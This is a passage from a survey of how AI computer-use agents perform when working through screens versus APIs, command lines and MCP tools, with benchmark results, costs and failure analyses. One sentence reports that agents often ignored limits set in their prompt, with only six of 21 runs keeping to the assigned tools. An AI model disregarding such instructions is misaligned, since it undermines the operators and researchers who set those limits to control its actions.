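The number of API endpoints mattered less than whether they covered what people do on the site. The map site had only 53 endpoints, but they were enough for most of its tasks. On GitLab, the map site and the shopping site, giving the agent a browser as well as the API raised the success rate by less than one percentage point.

The browser helped much more on the forum, where the hybrid agent succeeded more often than the other two agents combined. It probably did so by using both methods within a task. In a store management task, for example, the agent had to delete a product's negative reviews. The API had no operation for this, and finding the right product by browsing took too many steps. The hybrid agent got the product's address from the API and then deleted the reviews in the browser.

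Song and colleagues also had to write some of the commands. The forum's API had 18 endpoints and no way to vote on a post. They added 13 endpoints modelled on Reddit, and the API agent's success rate on forum tasks rose from 9.4% to 18.9%. They also used GPT-4o to write the forum's API documentation, because it had none. In a sample of 100 tasks from all the sites, the API agent completed 33 and made mistakes on 17. The other 50 were impossible with the APIs alone.

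These results are good evidence that an API helps when it covers the task, and that a model can use one after reading about it. They are weaker evidence against browsing, because the browsing agent was poor. AgentOccam, which Yang and colleagues also released in 2024, completed 43.1% of WebArena's tasks, more than the hybrid agent, using only the browser and the older GPT-4-turbo.

Many websites have no public API for the things their customers do. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) proposes that agents find the undocumented APIs that websites use internally and share them with each other. People would then not have to document each site by hand, although a site's internal API can change without notice.

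### Agents that search, open and find

The most direct descendants of WebGPT are the search tools that AI companies now offer with their models. OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide for developers, lists three actions:

| Current action | Closest WebGPT command |
|---|---|
| `search` | `Search <query>` |
| `open_page` | `Clicked on link <link ID>` |
| `find_in_page` | `Find in page: <text>` |

Answers still come with citations, but developers no longer have to train a model to use the commands. According to *Web search*, Microsoft's guide to the same tool on its own service, a developer only has to include the tool in a request, and the model decides whether to use it. In deep research mode, the model can keep searching and reading for several minutes.

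Like WebGPT's commands, these actions can find and read a page but cannot fill in a form on it. OpenAI ran into this limit in early 2025, when it offered two separate agents. Its deep research agent searched the web and wrote reports. Operator, which used the CUA model, clicked and typed in a browser.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) explains why the company combined deep research and Operator. Deep research could not operate a website to narrow its results or reach pages that required a login. Operator could do both, but it was not suited to detailed analysis or long reports. OpenAI also found that people often gave Operator tasks that suited deep research better.

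ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, had a visual browser, a text browser, a terminal for running commands, and access to APIs. It could read a user's calendar through an API, use the text browser for long articles, and switch to the visual browser for a site that required clicking. Users could also connect services such as Gmail, but only to let the agent read information. Before it could act on one of those sites, the user had to log in through the browser.

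The combined agent scored 68.9% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, 17.4 percentage points more than deep research. OpenAI did not report how much of this gain came from the visual browser and how much from a better model. On SpreadsheetBench, a test of editing spreadsheets, the agent scored 35.3%, or 45.5% when it could edit the file directly. People scored 71.3%.

### The Model Context Protocol

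An agent that uses many services needs a way to find out what commands each one offers. Without a common format, a programmer has to write a separate connection between each service and each harness. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to standardise these connections.

A service makes its tools available through a program called an MCP server. The harness first sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a description of each tool. The official Model Context Protocol specification gives a weather tool as an example:

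| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | `get_weather` |
| Description | Get current weather information for a location |
| Input | `location`, a piece of text containing a city name or zip code; required |

The harness adds this description to the model's input. If someone asks about the weather in New York, the model can write a call to `get_weather` with `location` set to "New York". The harness sends the call to the server as a `tools/call` request and gives the result to the model. The agent test environment described in *MCPWorld* (2025) presents MCP tools to the model in the same format as the harness's own tools, so the model can handle both the same way.

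The server can add a tool without anyone retraining the model or rewriting the harness. For example, a shop with an MCP server could support discount codes by adding `apply_discount` to its list of tools. The shop still has to write the tool, and the model has to call it at the right time.

WebMCP applies the same idea to web pages. A site declares its own tools, and an agent that visits the page can call them instead of looking for the right buttons. The fictional mug shop could declare a tool for placing an order, with the product, colour and delivery address as inputs. The agent can still use the page for tasks that have no tool.

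MCP tools can also operate the screen. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) describes a set of them for clicking, typing and scrolling in Mac programs. The tools identify controls from accessibility data where possible, and otherwise from text on the screen or the image itself. With these tools, OpenAI's Codex agent completed 50.0% of a set of desktop tasks, up from 41.1%. The gain was about ten percentage points where programs provided good accessibility data and under six where they did not. The actions that MCP delivers to a model can therefore be as specific as checking the weather or as general as clicking.

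### CoAct-1: code as an action

An agent that can write its own code does not need a prepared tool for every operation. *CoAct-1* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2025) builds such an agent from three OpenAI models. o3 divides the task and assigns each part to one of the other two. The "Programmer", o4-mini, writes and runs Python or Bash scripts. The "GUI Operator", a model trained for computer use, clicks and types.

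The Programmer can resize a folder of images with one script, while the GUI Operator would have to open and save each image. When either finishes its part, another model summarises what it did. The planner uses this summary and a new screenshot to decide what to do next.

CoAct-1 completed 60.76% of OSWorld's tasks, compared with 55.98% for Agent S2.5, the best earlier agent in the comparison. CoAct-1 averaged 10.15 steps on the tasks it completed, while GTA-1 and UI-TARS, two leading agents that used only the screen, averaged about 15.

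The researchers also tested CoAct-1 without the Programmer and without the GUI Operator:

| Available actions | Office tasks | Everyday programs | Several programs | All tasks | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 40.9% | 16.2% | 29.6% | 35.7% | 1.14 |
| Screen only | 43.5% | 58.8% | 35.7% | 50.7% | 11.20 |
| Both | 64.8% | 66.5% | 47.9% | 60.8% | 10.15 |

Code added about ten percentage points overall and twice as much in office programs, where many tasks involve changing a whole column or document. It helped less with everyday programs such as the browser and email client. With code alone, the agent failed most tasks, so it still needed the screen.

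But code does not explain most of the difference in steps. The screen-only version averaged 11.20 steps, just one more than the full version, so CoAct-1 used fewer steps than GTA-1 and UI-TARS even without the Programmer. The step counts are also hard to compare because a 20-line script and a single click each count as one step. The averages cover only completed tasks, and the agents completed different ones. OpenAI's CUA averaged 6.14 steps, but its success rate was only about 31%.

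### OSWorld-MCP

In *OSWorld-MCP*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) gave models a set of ready-made tools for OSWorld's tasks. They thought it unfair to compare agents that could call tools with agents that could only click, so they wanted to test them all with the same tools.

The researchers first had o3 write code to solve OSWorld's tasks and turned 72 working solutions into tools. They then collected another 192 from existing MCP servers. Two reviewers checked each tool, and the researchers removed duplicates and tools that were useful for only one task. This left 158 tools for seven programs. They judged that tools could make 250 of the 361 tasks more efficient. For example, installing an extension in the VS Code editor takes at least four actions on the screen but only one tool call.

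At each step, the model could call a tool or use the mouse and keyboard. The harness showed the model only the tools for the program it was using. The table gives average results from three runs with a limit of 50 steps.

| Model | Success, screen only | Success with tools | Steps, screen only | Steps with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% | 40.3 | 29.7 |
| o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% | 44.8 | 32.1 |
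| Qwen3-VL | 33.8% | 39.1% | 25.6 | 21.1 |
| Seed1.5-VL | 34.0% | 38.4% | 23.8 | 23.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.3% | 24.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.9% | 14.8% | 30.5 | 37.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 gained the most from tools. They were poor at using the screen but could reason well, so tools let them carry out plans they could not execute by clicking. Claude 4 Sonnet gained only about three percentage points because it could already do many of the same tasks with the mouse. Qwen2.5-VL was also poor at using the screen, but tools hardly helped it and it took more steps.

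These gains may be larger than ordinary tools would provide, because just over a quarter of the tools in the original collection came from o3's solutions to the benchmark's tasks. The reviewers removed tools that fitted only one task, but the rest were still likely to suit the benchmark.

Gemini's success rate with a limit of 15 steps fell from 20.5% to 15.5% when the researchers showed it all 158 tools at once, which they attributed to the length of the descriptions. Tasks that needed several tools were also hard. Claude succeeded 16.7% of the time with tools on tasks that required four rounds of tool calls, and never without them.

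Jia and colleagues reported that even Claude had a "tool invocation rate" of only 36.3%, which they considered low. This rate is the share of tasks in which Claude both succeeded and made the right choice, calling a tool if one would help and otherwise using only the screen. It does not count every task in which Claude called a tool, and it cannot be higher than the success rate, which was 43.3%. On tasks where tools would help, Claude succeeded 42.4% of the time and used a tool in about five out of six of those successes, so its rate was low mostly because it failed tasks, not because it avoided tools.

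### Tools that models left unused

In August 2026, Fan and colleagues directly measured how often models called tools. They tested two versions of Qwen3-VL, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 309 tasks from OSWorld-MCP. Only one version reasoned in writing before it acted. Both had the same harness and instructions. At each step, a search system selected up to 18 relevant tools from a set of 120.

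| | Reasoning version | Non-reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Success, screen only | 30.5% | 25.4% |
| Success with tools | 34.5% | 19.5% |
| Tasks in which it called a tool | 17.8% | 10.4% |
| Same, where a suitable tool existed | 23.9% | 13.9% |
| Tasks it wrongly declared finished | 21.7% | 33.0% |

Tools helped the reasoning version but harmed the non-reasoning version. The researchers ran every test five times, and both differences were larger than they would expect from chance. They suggested that the non-reasoning version never considered whether to use a tool. It ignored the spreadsheet tools and sometimes invented tool names. But the two versions also differ in their training, so the comparison does not show that written reasoning caused the difference.

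The reasoning version also left most tools unused. Suitable tools existed for 16 of the 17 tasks in the VLC video player, but the model never called one. Calling a tool did not always help. The model used tools most often in the word processor, in 52% of tasks, and its success rate there fell from 51.3% to 45.2%. Some of its calls had the wrong inputs.

Some success rates changed even when the model called no tools. The reasoning version's rate rose from 24.7% to 40.0% in VLC, and the non-reasoning version's rate fell from 57.7% to 34.6% in the image editor GIMP. The researchers attributed such changes to the different prompt and to variation between runs. Adding tools to a prompt can change how a model uses the screen, so a change in score does not by itself show whether the tools worked.

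Fan and colleagues then tried to increase tool use through reinforcement learning. A bonus for calling tools raised the share of spreadsheet tasks in which the model used them from 3% to 33%, but its success rate on new tasks did not improve.

Training was more successful at reducing the number of screenshots. After a successful tool call, the model already has the result as text, so the harness can leave out the next screenshot. The researchers did this and also kept only the last two screenshots instead of four. The success rate initially fell by 3.9 percentage points. After they retrained the model under these conditions, the rate reached 37.8%, compared with 33.0% for the version with more screenshots, and the input cost about half as much. Leaving out the screenshot carries some risk, because a call can run without an error and still do nothing. For example, a find-and-replace tool may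 return a success message after making no replacements.

### ToolCUA: training a model to choose

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolCUA*, had found in May that tools lowered the scores of several strong models. They used the OSWorld-MCP tasks that were possible to complete:

| Model | Screen only | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61.9% | 48.4% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 52.6% | 40.5% |
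| Claude 4 Sonnet | 47.7% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 41.1% | 38.1% |
| ToolCUA-8B | 42.9% | 46.8% |

Tools lowered Claude 4 Sonnet's score by 4.2 percentage points here but raised it by 3.2 in Jia and colleagues' test. The two teams overlap and used the same benchmark, but the sets of tasks differ and the harnesses may differ too. Neither test is enough to conclude that tools generally help or harm a model.

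Hu and colleagues thought that models did badly partly because they had seen few examples of switching between tools and the screen. Recording such examples is expensive, so they made them from existing records of agents that used only the screen. A language model invented tools that could have replaced parts of each record, such as a tool that opens the browser's language settings in place of several clicks. The model checked that each tool's expected result matched the screenshot at the end of the steps it replaced. The researchers then changed some of the tool calls back into clicks and removed those tools from the list, so that the agent would also learn to use the screen when no tool was available.

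They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL on these examples and then used reinforcement learning on the steps where it had to switch. In the last stage, the agent practised on whole tasks with real tools, and each attempt earned the reward

*R* = *R*_format + *R*_success + 0.4 × *R*_tool + 0.2 × *R*_length

The first two terms reward valid actions and a completed task. *R*_tool is 1 if the agent used a tool on a task labelled as suitable for tools, or used none on a task labelled as unsuitable. *R*_length is higher for shorter attempts. *R*_tool and *R*_length are both zero if the attempt fails.

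If attempts at a task, both successful and failed, average 20 steps and the limit is 30, a successful attempt with 15 steps has an *R*_length of 1 + (20 − 15)/20 = 1.25, which adds 0.25 to the reward. A successful attempt with 25 steps has an *R*_length of e^(−5/10), or about 0.61, which adds 0.12. The agent can therefore get a higher reward by replacing clicks with a tool when this saves steps.

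ToolCUA succeeded on 46.85% of tasks with tools and 42.9% without them, and tools reduced its average steps from 19.4 to 14.9. Before training, the model scored 28.2% with tools and 29.0% without. Most of the improvement therefore came from training that also improved the agent's use of the screen, while the tools added 3.9 percentage points.

ToolCUA benefited from tools after training, whereas Fan and colleagues' bonus only made their model call tools more often. This may be because ToolCUA learned from worked examples of tool calls before it practised choosing between tools and the screen, but the two projects differ in too many ways to be sure.

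### Rebuilding programs from their screens

Some tasks require an agent to both write code and operate a graphical interface. In Alibaba's *RecreationWorld* (September 2026), an agent must build a copy of a working program. It can use the original but, except on the web, cannot see its code. It has to find out what the buttons do, write the copy, run it and compare it with the original. The benchmark has 250 tasks, 50 each for Ubuntu, macOS, Windows, Android and the web. Hidden tests check how the copy behaves and looks.

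GPT-6 Astra scored highest of ten models, with 58.1%, but passed every behavioural test on only 2.8% of tasks. Claude Opus 5 came second with 44.2%. The agents were better at reproducing a program's appearance than its behaviour. In one copy of a photo collage program, "Undo" restored the arrangement of the photos but did not reverse a photo's rotation.

The researchers analysed how four of the models used their tools. GPT-6 Astra used the screen most, in 72.9% of its calls (49.5% observed an interface and 23.4% operated one). GLM-5.3, which scored 24.4% on the benchmark, used it in about 42%. GPT-6 Astra also tried more kinds of interaction and opened more of the original program's windows.

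This does not show that using the screen more caused the higher score. GPT-6 Astra may be a better model, and GLM-5.3 could not see screenshots. The task also favours looking at the screen, since the agent can discover most of what the program does only by using it. Counting calls overstates the screen's share of the work, because each click can count as a call, while a command that runs a long script counts only once.

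Even an agent that needs the screen can take several actions between model calls. In a separate test on 50 Windows programs, Claude Opus 4.8 could write JavaScript that combined several screen actions and selected which observations to return. The copies were about as good as those it made by calling each action separately. The average time per task fell from 4.12 to 3.04 hours, and the estimated cost from $90.50 to $41.58. Each method ran once per task, and the cost comparison covers only the 39 tasks with complete records, so the exact saving is uncertain.

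## 2025 to 2026: the same tasks done by screen and by command

Most earlier comparisons changed more than the interface. Song and colleagues' API agent beat a browsing agent that was weak even for 2024, and OSWorld-MCP added tools to the mouse and keyboard instead of replacing them. In a direct comparison, the same model attempts the same tasks from the same starting point, once through the screen and once through commands, and the same program checks both results, though the outcome still depends on what the commands can do.

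### Programming in a code editor

*Programming with Pixels* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) tested agents on 300 software tasks in the VS Code editor, such as completing a function, fixing a bug, recreating a web page from an image and changing the editor's settings. One agent could use only the keyboard and mouse, while the other could also edit files and run commands through two text APIs.

Claude 4 Sonnet, the best model tested, scored 22.9% with the screen alone and 50.7% with the two APIs. The specialised programming agent mini-swe-agent, which used the same model and worked entirely through text, scored 48.8%.

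The APIs mainly helped the agent get code into a file. On HumanEval, a set of short functions to complete, the agent scored 100% with the APIs and 25% without them. The model could evidently write the functions but often failed to enter them by clicking and typing. In another task, an agent typed "50" into the settings page's search bar instead of the box for line width. The APIs made little difference on tasks about the editor itself, where the agent scored 40.0% with the screen alone and 38.3% with the APIs.

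The gap between the two agents shrank with each version of Claude Sonnet, from 35.0 percentage points for version 3.5 to 31.7 for version 3.7 and 27.8 for version 4. All three date from 2024 or 2025, so the results are weak evidence of the gap for a model from late 2026. The test also stopped every attempt after 20 steps, which favours commands because one command can replace many clicks.

The agents also failed to use features that were available to them. Claude succeeded 25% of the time when asked to rename parts of a program or move them between files, but 75% of the time when told which editor tools to use. Aggarwal and Welleck then packaged common editor features, such as the live preview of a web page, as tools. With these tools, the score for copying web pages rose from 48.1% to 79.5%, although the agent could already use all of the features with the mouse.

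### 440 desktop tasks

The largest direct comparison, *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026), tested agents on 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications. Most of the tasks came from *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which introduced 1,000 desktop tasks with programs that check the software's final state.

Zhou and colleagues chose applications that already had commands from CLI-Anything, a project that packages desktop software as command-line tools. They rewrote the original step-by-step instructions to describe only the desired result, and removed tasks that made sense in only one interface. The screen and command agents received the same instructions and starting files. An agent passed a task only if it passed every check.

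The screen agents saw screenshots and could click, drag, scroll and type, but could not open a terminal or run a script. The command agents could inspect files but could change them only through CLI-Anything's commands. Without this rule, a model could write a Python program to edit the file directly, and the test would measure its programming ability.

The researchers set these limits in the prompt and relied on the models to obey them, which models do not always do. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a comparison of MCP tools and command lines, found that only six of 21 runs used the assigned MCP tools exclusively.

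The best screen agent, GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of tasks, and the best command agent, GPT-5.5, passed 48.2%. These are different models, and the gap is much larger when the model is the same:

| Model | Screen | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 48.2% |

The agents in each pair still ran in different harnesses. The command agents ran in Codex or Claude Code, the two companies' programming agents, while the screen agents ran in a loop of screenshots and actions.

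GPT-5.5 passed twice as many tasks as GPT-5.4 with the same commands, so the quality of the commands cannot explain all of GPT-5.4's failures. Because the study has no screen result for GPT-5.5, it cannot show whether the newer model still did better with a mouse than with commands.

### Which work suited which interface

The table shows the percentage of tasks passed in each kind of work. The last column is from a later test, run after the researchers added missing commands.

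| Work | GPT-5.4, screen | GPT-5.4, commands | GPT-5.5, commands | GPT-5.5, added commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual design | 47.1 | 47.1 | 54.9 | 66.7 |
| Audio | 73.5 | 20.4 | 42.9 | 81.6 |
| Notes and references | 42.9 | 8.2 | 22.4 | 81.6 |
| 3D design | 46.9 | 61.2 | 67.3 | 73.5 |
| Graphics debugging | 51.2 | 4.9 | 9.8 | 48.8 |
| Documents | 51.3 | 5.1 | 64.1 | 56.4 |
| Video and streaming | 60.5 | 36.8 | 60.5 | 86.8 |
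| Spreadsheets | 61.1 | 0.0 | 47.2 | 41.7 |
| Presentations | 78.1 | 9.4 | 46.9 | 65.6 |
| Video calls | 70.0 | 5.0 | 50.0 | 95.0 |
| Game development | 84.2 | 89.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Web browser | 88.2 | 0.0 | 35.3 | 35.3 |
| All tasks | 59.1 | 24.3 | 48.2 | 69.3 |

Screen agents were more consistent across categories. GPT-5.4's scores ranged from 42.9% to 88.2%, while GPT-5.5's with the original commands ranged from 9.8% to 100%. However, the scores imply only 17 browser tasks and 19 game development tasks, so one task changes the score in either category by more than five percentage points.

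Tasks that look visual did not always suit screen agents. One task was to draw a four-page diagram of a software system, with named pages, labelled shapes and connecting lines. Every command agent passed, because the commands could add a page, shape or line directly. The screen agents all failed, and in the attempts the researchers examined, they ran out of steps after drawing only part of the diagram.

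The results reversed when the agents had to add four chapter labels to a recording in the audio editor Audacity. All the screen agents used the program's ordinary menus and passed. The command agents failed because their commands did not reliably save the labels in the project file.

Zhou and colleagues concluded that the kind of application matters less than how each interface represents the work. A saved diagram, for example, is a list of shapes and connections, so it suits commands if the right ones exist.

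### How the agents failed

The researchers examined 80 failed attempts by GPT-5.4 with the screen and 80 by GPT-5.5 with commands, and gave each a main cause:

| Interface | Main cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | A command was missing or did not work as described | 93.8% |
| Screen | The agent did the steps wrongly, in the wrong order or not at all | 61.3% |
| Screen | The agent could not find the right menu, setting or button | 38.7% |

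In one task, a command agent had to change the labels of four objects in FreeCAD, a 3D design program. The command required its own file format and crashed when it opened an ordinary FreeCAD file. The agent found no other command for the job and declared the task infeasible.

Other command agents had to guess at settings they could not see. One tried to change Audacity's default sample format, which the commands did not cover. It picked a setting with a plausible name, but Audacity stored the real one elsewhere.

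Screen agents sometimes stopped too soon. One created the right audio labels and went through an export dialog, but the exported file did not exist. The agent did not check for the file before reporting that it had finished.

A few command failures depended on how the checks were written. One agent added a sphere to a FreeCAD document and labelled it "Planet", as instructed. It also used "Planet" as the object's internal name, while the checker looked for "Sphere", the name FreeCAD's interface assigns by default. All the checks on the sphere failed, although the instruction had not mentioned the internal name. Using the same checks for both agents is fairer than using different ones, but checks written for screen tasks can favour the agent that uses the screen.

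The researchers also tested whether screen agents failed because they did not know the procedure. For 176 tasks, they gave GPT-5.4 detailed directions, including which menus to open and which dialogs to confirm. The average time fell from 397 to 315 seconds, but the pass rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, or one extra task. By contrast, Claude improved greatly in *Programming with Pixels* when told which tool to use, although that result covered only one type of task and an older model. GPT-5.4 could apparently find most of the menus eventually but had more trouble carrying out a long series of steps.

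### Adding the missing commands

Zhou and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 compare the code for each application's commands with everything the checkers could test, to measure how much of the work the commands could do. The original commands could reliably produce the right result for 37.6% of the checks.

This figure is not a limit on the share of tasks an agent could pass. OpenComputer's tasks have about seven checks each on average. If each check had an independent 37.6% chance of being covered, a task with seven would be possible with a probability of

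0.376⁷ ≈ 0.001

or one task in a thousand. GPT-5.5 passed 48.2%. The covered checks must therefore have been concentrated in certain tasks, or have come up more often than the others. Some commands that the researchers counted as only partly adequate may also have been good enough for particular tasks.

GPT-5.5 next wrote or repaired the missing commands and tested them with the real checkers until they covered every check. With the new commands, it passed 69.3% of the tasks, up from 48.2%. The gains were largest where the original commands had been poorest. In the note-taking program Obsidian and the reference manager Zotero, its pass rate rose from 22.4% to 81.6%. It passed three fewer document tasks and two fewer spreadsheet tasks, but these small falls could be chance.

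The researchers call 69.3% an upper bound because the new commands were designed with knowledge of the test. If a checker would look for chapter labels in a saved Audacity file, GPT-5.5 could make sure a command put them there. Someone writing commands for real users can't know everything they will ask for. The result estimates how well GPT-5.5 could do if its commands covered exactly what the tasks required, and it would probably do worse with an ordinary set.

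GPT-5.5 still failed 30.7% of tasks when a working command existed for every check, so a model that was better at choosing and combining commands could score higher. The result also does not show that commands beat the screen by ten points, because the 59.1% screen score came from an older model and the screen agents had no comparable help from the checks.

Kim and colleagues objected in 2023 that someone has to engineer each tool by hand. GPT-5.5 did much of that engineering here, but the researchers supervised each stage and supplied the list of what to build. It is not yet known whether a system can reach similar coverage without that supervision. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) proposes having software automatically build and verify basic operations for an application, along with commands for reading a document's state and error messages that help the agent recover.

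### When both interfaces offer the same operations

In November 2026, Aggarwal and Welleck ran a smaller test that avoided the problem of missing commands, using the four programs they had built for the computer vision competitions. Gemini Flash could operate each program either by clicking its controls or by calling the same operations as text. The model and task inputs were the same for both methods.

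| Task | Text calls | Screen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow directions through a 3D scene | 83.9 | 85.2 | +1.3 |
| Find a place by asking a guide | 67.4 | 63.4 | −4.0 |
| Mark part of an object in a 3D scan | 26.7 | 28.1 | +1.4 |
| Mark described objects in a video | 95.8 | 94.6 | −1.2 |

The scores were within four points of each other, and using the screen scored higher on two of the four tasks. Aggarwal and Welleck expect sufficiently capable agents to do equally well through either interface, though perhaps not equally fast.

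This design isolates the effect of clicking better than *GUI vs. CLI* does, because both versions of the agent could perform the same operations. For the same reason, it cannot show how agents would do with ordinary software, where the screen and the API often offer different operations. Using the mouse would also be harder in a crowded program with small icons than with controls designed for an agent.

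Aggarwal and Welleck also cite *ApprenticeBench* (2026), from the agent developer NeoCognition. They say it shows that the strongest agents succeed at least as often through the screen as through APIs. They give no scores or task details, so this is weaker evidence than their own table.

Commands that offer the same operations can still produce different results. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) compared MCP tools with an equally capable command line. On ALFWorld, the open model Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 with MCP and 56.7 with the command line. On WebShop, MCP scored slightly higher, 64.4 to 59.5. The results of a single study of "commands" may therefore depend as much on the commands' format as on the choice between commands and a screen.

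### How much of OSWorld needs a mouse

Many tasks in OSWorld, the benchmark usually cited as evidence that models have learned to operate a screen, require little clicking. Epoch AI examined all 361 tasks in a recent version and found that an agent could do about 15% with only a terminal. In another 30%, it could replace much of the intended screen use with typed commands and Python scripts.

One OSWorld task is to install a VS Code extension from a file. A person might look through the menus, but a single typed command also works. Another task is to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. The agent has to look at the screen to see which file is open, and a short script can then make the changes. OSWorld checks only the final result, so either method can pass.

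An agent without a code tool can still run code if it has a keyboard, because it can open a terminal and type commands. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install Python packages for handling spreadsheets even though its harness gave it no tool for running code. A "screen only" score on OSWorld can therefore reflect a good deal of programming.

Some arithmetic shows what the scores can still establish. Let *s* be an agent's success rate and *q* the share of tasks it could pass with little or no use of the mouse. Even if it passed all of those, its success rate on the others must be at least

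(*s* − *q*) / (1 − *q*)

Besides the 45% of tasks that Epoch AI identified, about 8% are impossible, and an agent passes those by saying so. If the two groups don't overlap, *q*, the share of tasks that don't need substantial use of the interface, is 53%. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0%, so it must then have passed at least 70% of the tasks that do. OpenAI's CUA scored 38.1% in 2025, which is less than *q*, so it could have reached that score without passing any of them.

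This calculation is deliberately pessimistic. Many agents clicked through tasks they could have scripted, and most tasks in the 30% group still require some use of the screen. The recent scores are good evidence that models can operate ordinary software. But a rise of a few points could come from better scripting or from better guesses about what the instructions mean, since Epoch AI found many of them ambiguous.

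Epoch AI also found serious errors in about 10% of tasks. Its percentages are based on two authors' judgements. One classified every task, the other reviewed a sample, and most of the published figures reflect how often they agreed.

*GUI vs. CLI* was a stricter test of screen use than OSWorld because it forbade terminals and scripts. GPT-5.4 passed 59.1% of the tasks, compared with the 75.0% OpenAI reported for the model on OSWorld. The two sets of tasks also differ, so the ban on scripts may explain only part of the gap, or none of it.

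### Time per task and time per success

In *GUI vs. CLI*, the command agents took less time per task but failed more often. The last two columns below show the average time divided by the pass rate, which is the total time spent for each task passed.

| Model | Screen, per task | Commands, per task | Screen, per task passed | Commands, per task passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 456 s | 254 s | 771 s | 1,047 s |
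| Claude Opus 4.7 | 346 s | 249 s | 620 s | 1,024 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 245 s | 209 s | 500 s | 828 s |

With commands, all three models took less time per attempt but more time per task passed. Some of the speed may come from agents giving up when they found no suitable command. With the added commands, GPT-5.5 averaged 163 seconds per task, or 235 seconds per task passed, so commands could be much faster when they covered what the task required.

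In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) measured speed and cost more carefully, but only for agents that used the screen. They ran every agent on the same type of virtual machine, using 50 OSWorld tasks chosen to give scores close to those for the full set.

| Agent and reasoning setting | Score | Time per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 61.8% | 74 s |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 87.6% | 86 s |
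| GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8% | 90 s |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 91.6% | 127 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | 127 s |

Gemini 3.8 Flash matched GPT-6 Astra's best score in almost the same time, but cost $0.11 per task instead of $0.71. The cost of using a screen can therefore vary more than sixfold between models that score equally well.

Much of the delay comes from the number of exchanges with the model. GPT-6 Astra took 183 seconds per task when limited to one action at a time, compared with 127 seconds without that limit, and its score was the same. Raising the reasoning effort of an older model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, from low to medium cut its average time from 492 to 268 seconds and raised its score from 33.6% to 57.6%, because it wasted fewer steps on failed actions.

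Speeding up the computer itself did not help. The researchers cut the time GPT-6 Astra spent waiting for actions and screenshots from 12.7 to 0.3 seconds per task, but its total time rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds. Screenshots now arrived before a dialog had opened, so the model had to request another.

These results show how to make a screen agent faster, but not how much time commands would save on the same tasks. The harness also affects speed and score. At low effort, GPT-5.6 Luna took almost twice as long in Codex as in a simpler harness, but it scored higher.

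### The 45-fold estimate

Reflex's *Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs* compares costs on a single task, carried out on an administration page for an online shop. The agent had to find the customer named Smith with the most orders, accept all of that customer's pending reviews and mark the most recent pending order as delivered. Reflex makes software for building web applications, including a plugin that generates APIs for them, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

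Both agents used Claude Sonnet and the same running application. One worked from screenshots through browser-use, an open-source harness, and the other called the functions behind the page's buttons.

| Average | Screen | API |
|---|---|---|
| Steps or calls | 53 | 8 |
| Time | 1,003 s | 20 s |
| Input tokens | 550,976 | 12,151 |
| Output tokens | 37,962 | 934 |
| Runs | 3 | 5 |

The figure of 45 is the ratio of input tokens, not of measured bills. The three screen runs each used between 407,000 and 751,000 input tokens, so the ratio could be from about 34 to 62, depending on the run.

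The screen agent also needed more help. With the original six-sentence instruction, it accepted one of four pending reviews and missed the other three, which were further down the page. Reflex then wrote a 14-step guide to the page, and the results in the table come from runs with that guide. The API agent did not need a guide, because the response to its request for the customer's pending reviews was not limited to the rows visible on the page.

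Reflex's argument that better models will not reduce the number of steps, because the interface determines it, is only partly right. A screen agent has to see a page before it can read it, but *cua-speedrun* shows that current models can send several actions between screenshots. In *GUI vs. CLI*, the same model took at most 1.8 times as long per task with the screen, compared with about 50 times in Reflex's test. The API in that test offered exactly the functions the task needed, whereas many of the commands in *GUI vs. CLI* were missing or broken.

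The harness can affect cost by a similar amount. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, five widely used harnesses cost between 5 and 28 times as much as two simpler ones on one programming task, all without MCP tools. The cost ratios between MCP and the command line ranged from 0.43 to 29, too widely to say which was cheaper. Reflex also ran its two agents with different software, so some of the difference between them may come from that software rather than the screen.

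Reflex's test is good evidence that an API can be far cheaper when it fits the task, but the factor of 45 does not apply generally. Combining the two methods can also save money, though less. In *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026), an agent that mixed typed commands, accessibility data and clicks completed 25 of 28 Mac tasks at about half the cost of another interface, which completed 24.

None of these figures includes the cost of building the commands. If an API costs $1,000 to write and test and saves $2 per task, it recovers that cost after 500 runs, which a busy shop might reach in a week. For a form that someone fills in once a year, the agent that clicks is cheaper even if it uses 45 times as many tokens.

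## 2021 to 2026: mistakes, attacks and permissions under each interface

A mistake by an agent that can only search and read usually produces a bad answer, while an agent that can click anything on a screen can also mistakenly spend money, delete files or message the wrong person.

### What WebGPT could change

Nakano and colleagues gave WebGPT live access to the web during training and when it answered questions. It could affect the outside world only by sending queries to Bing and following existing links. They considered the risk very low, because the model could not edit a page directly and seemed far from capable of getting around its limits.

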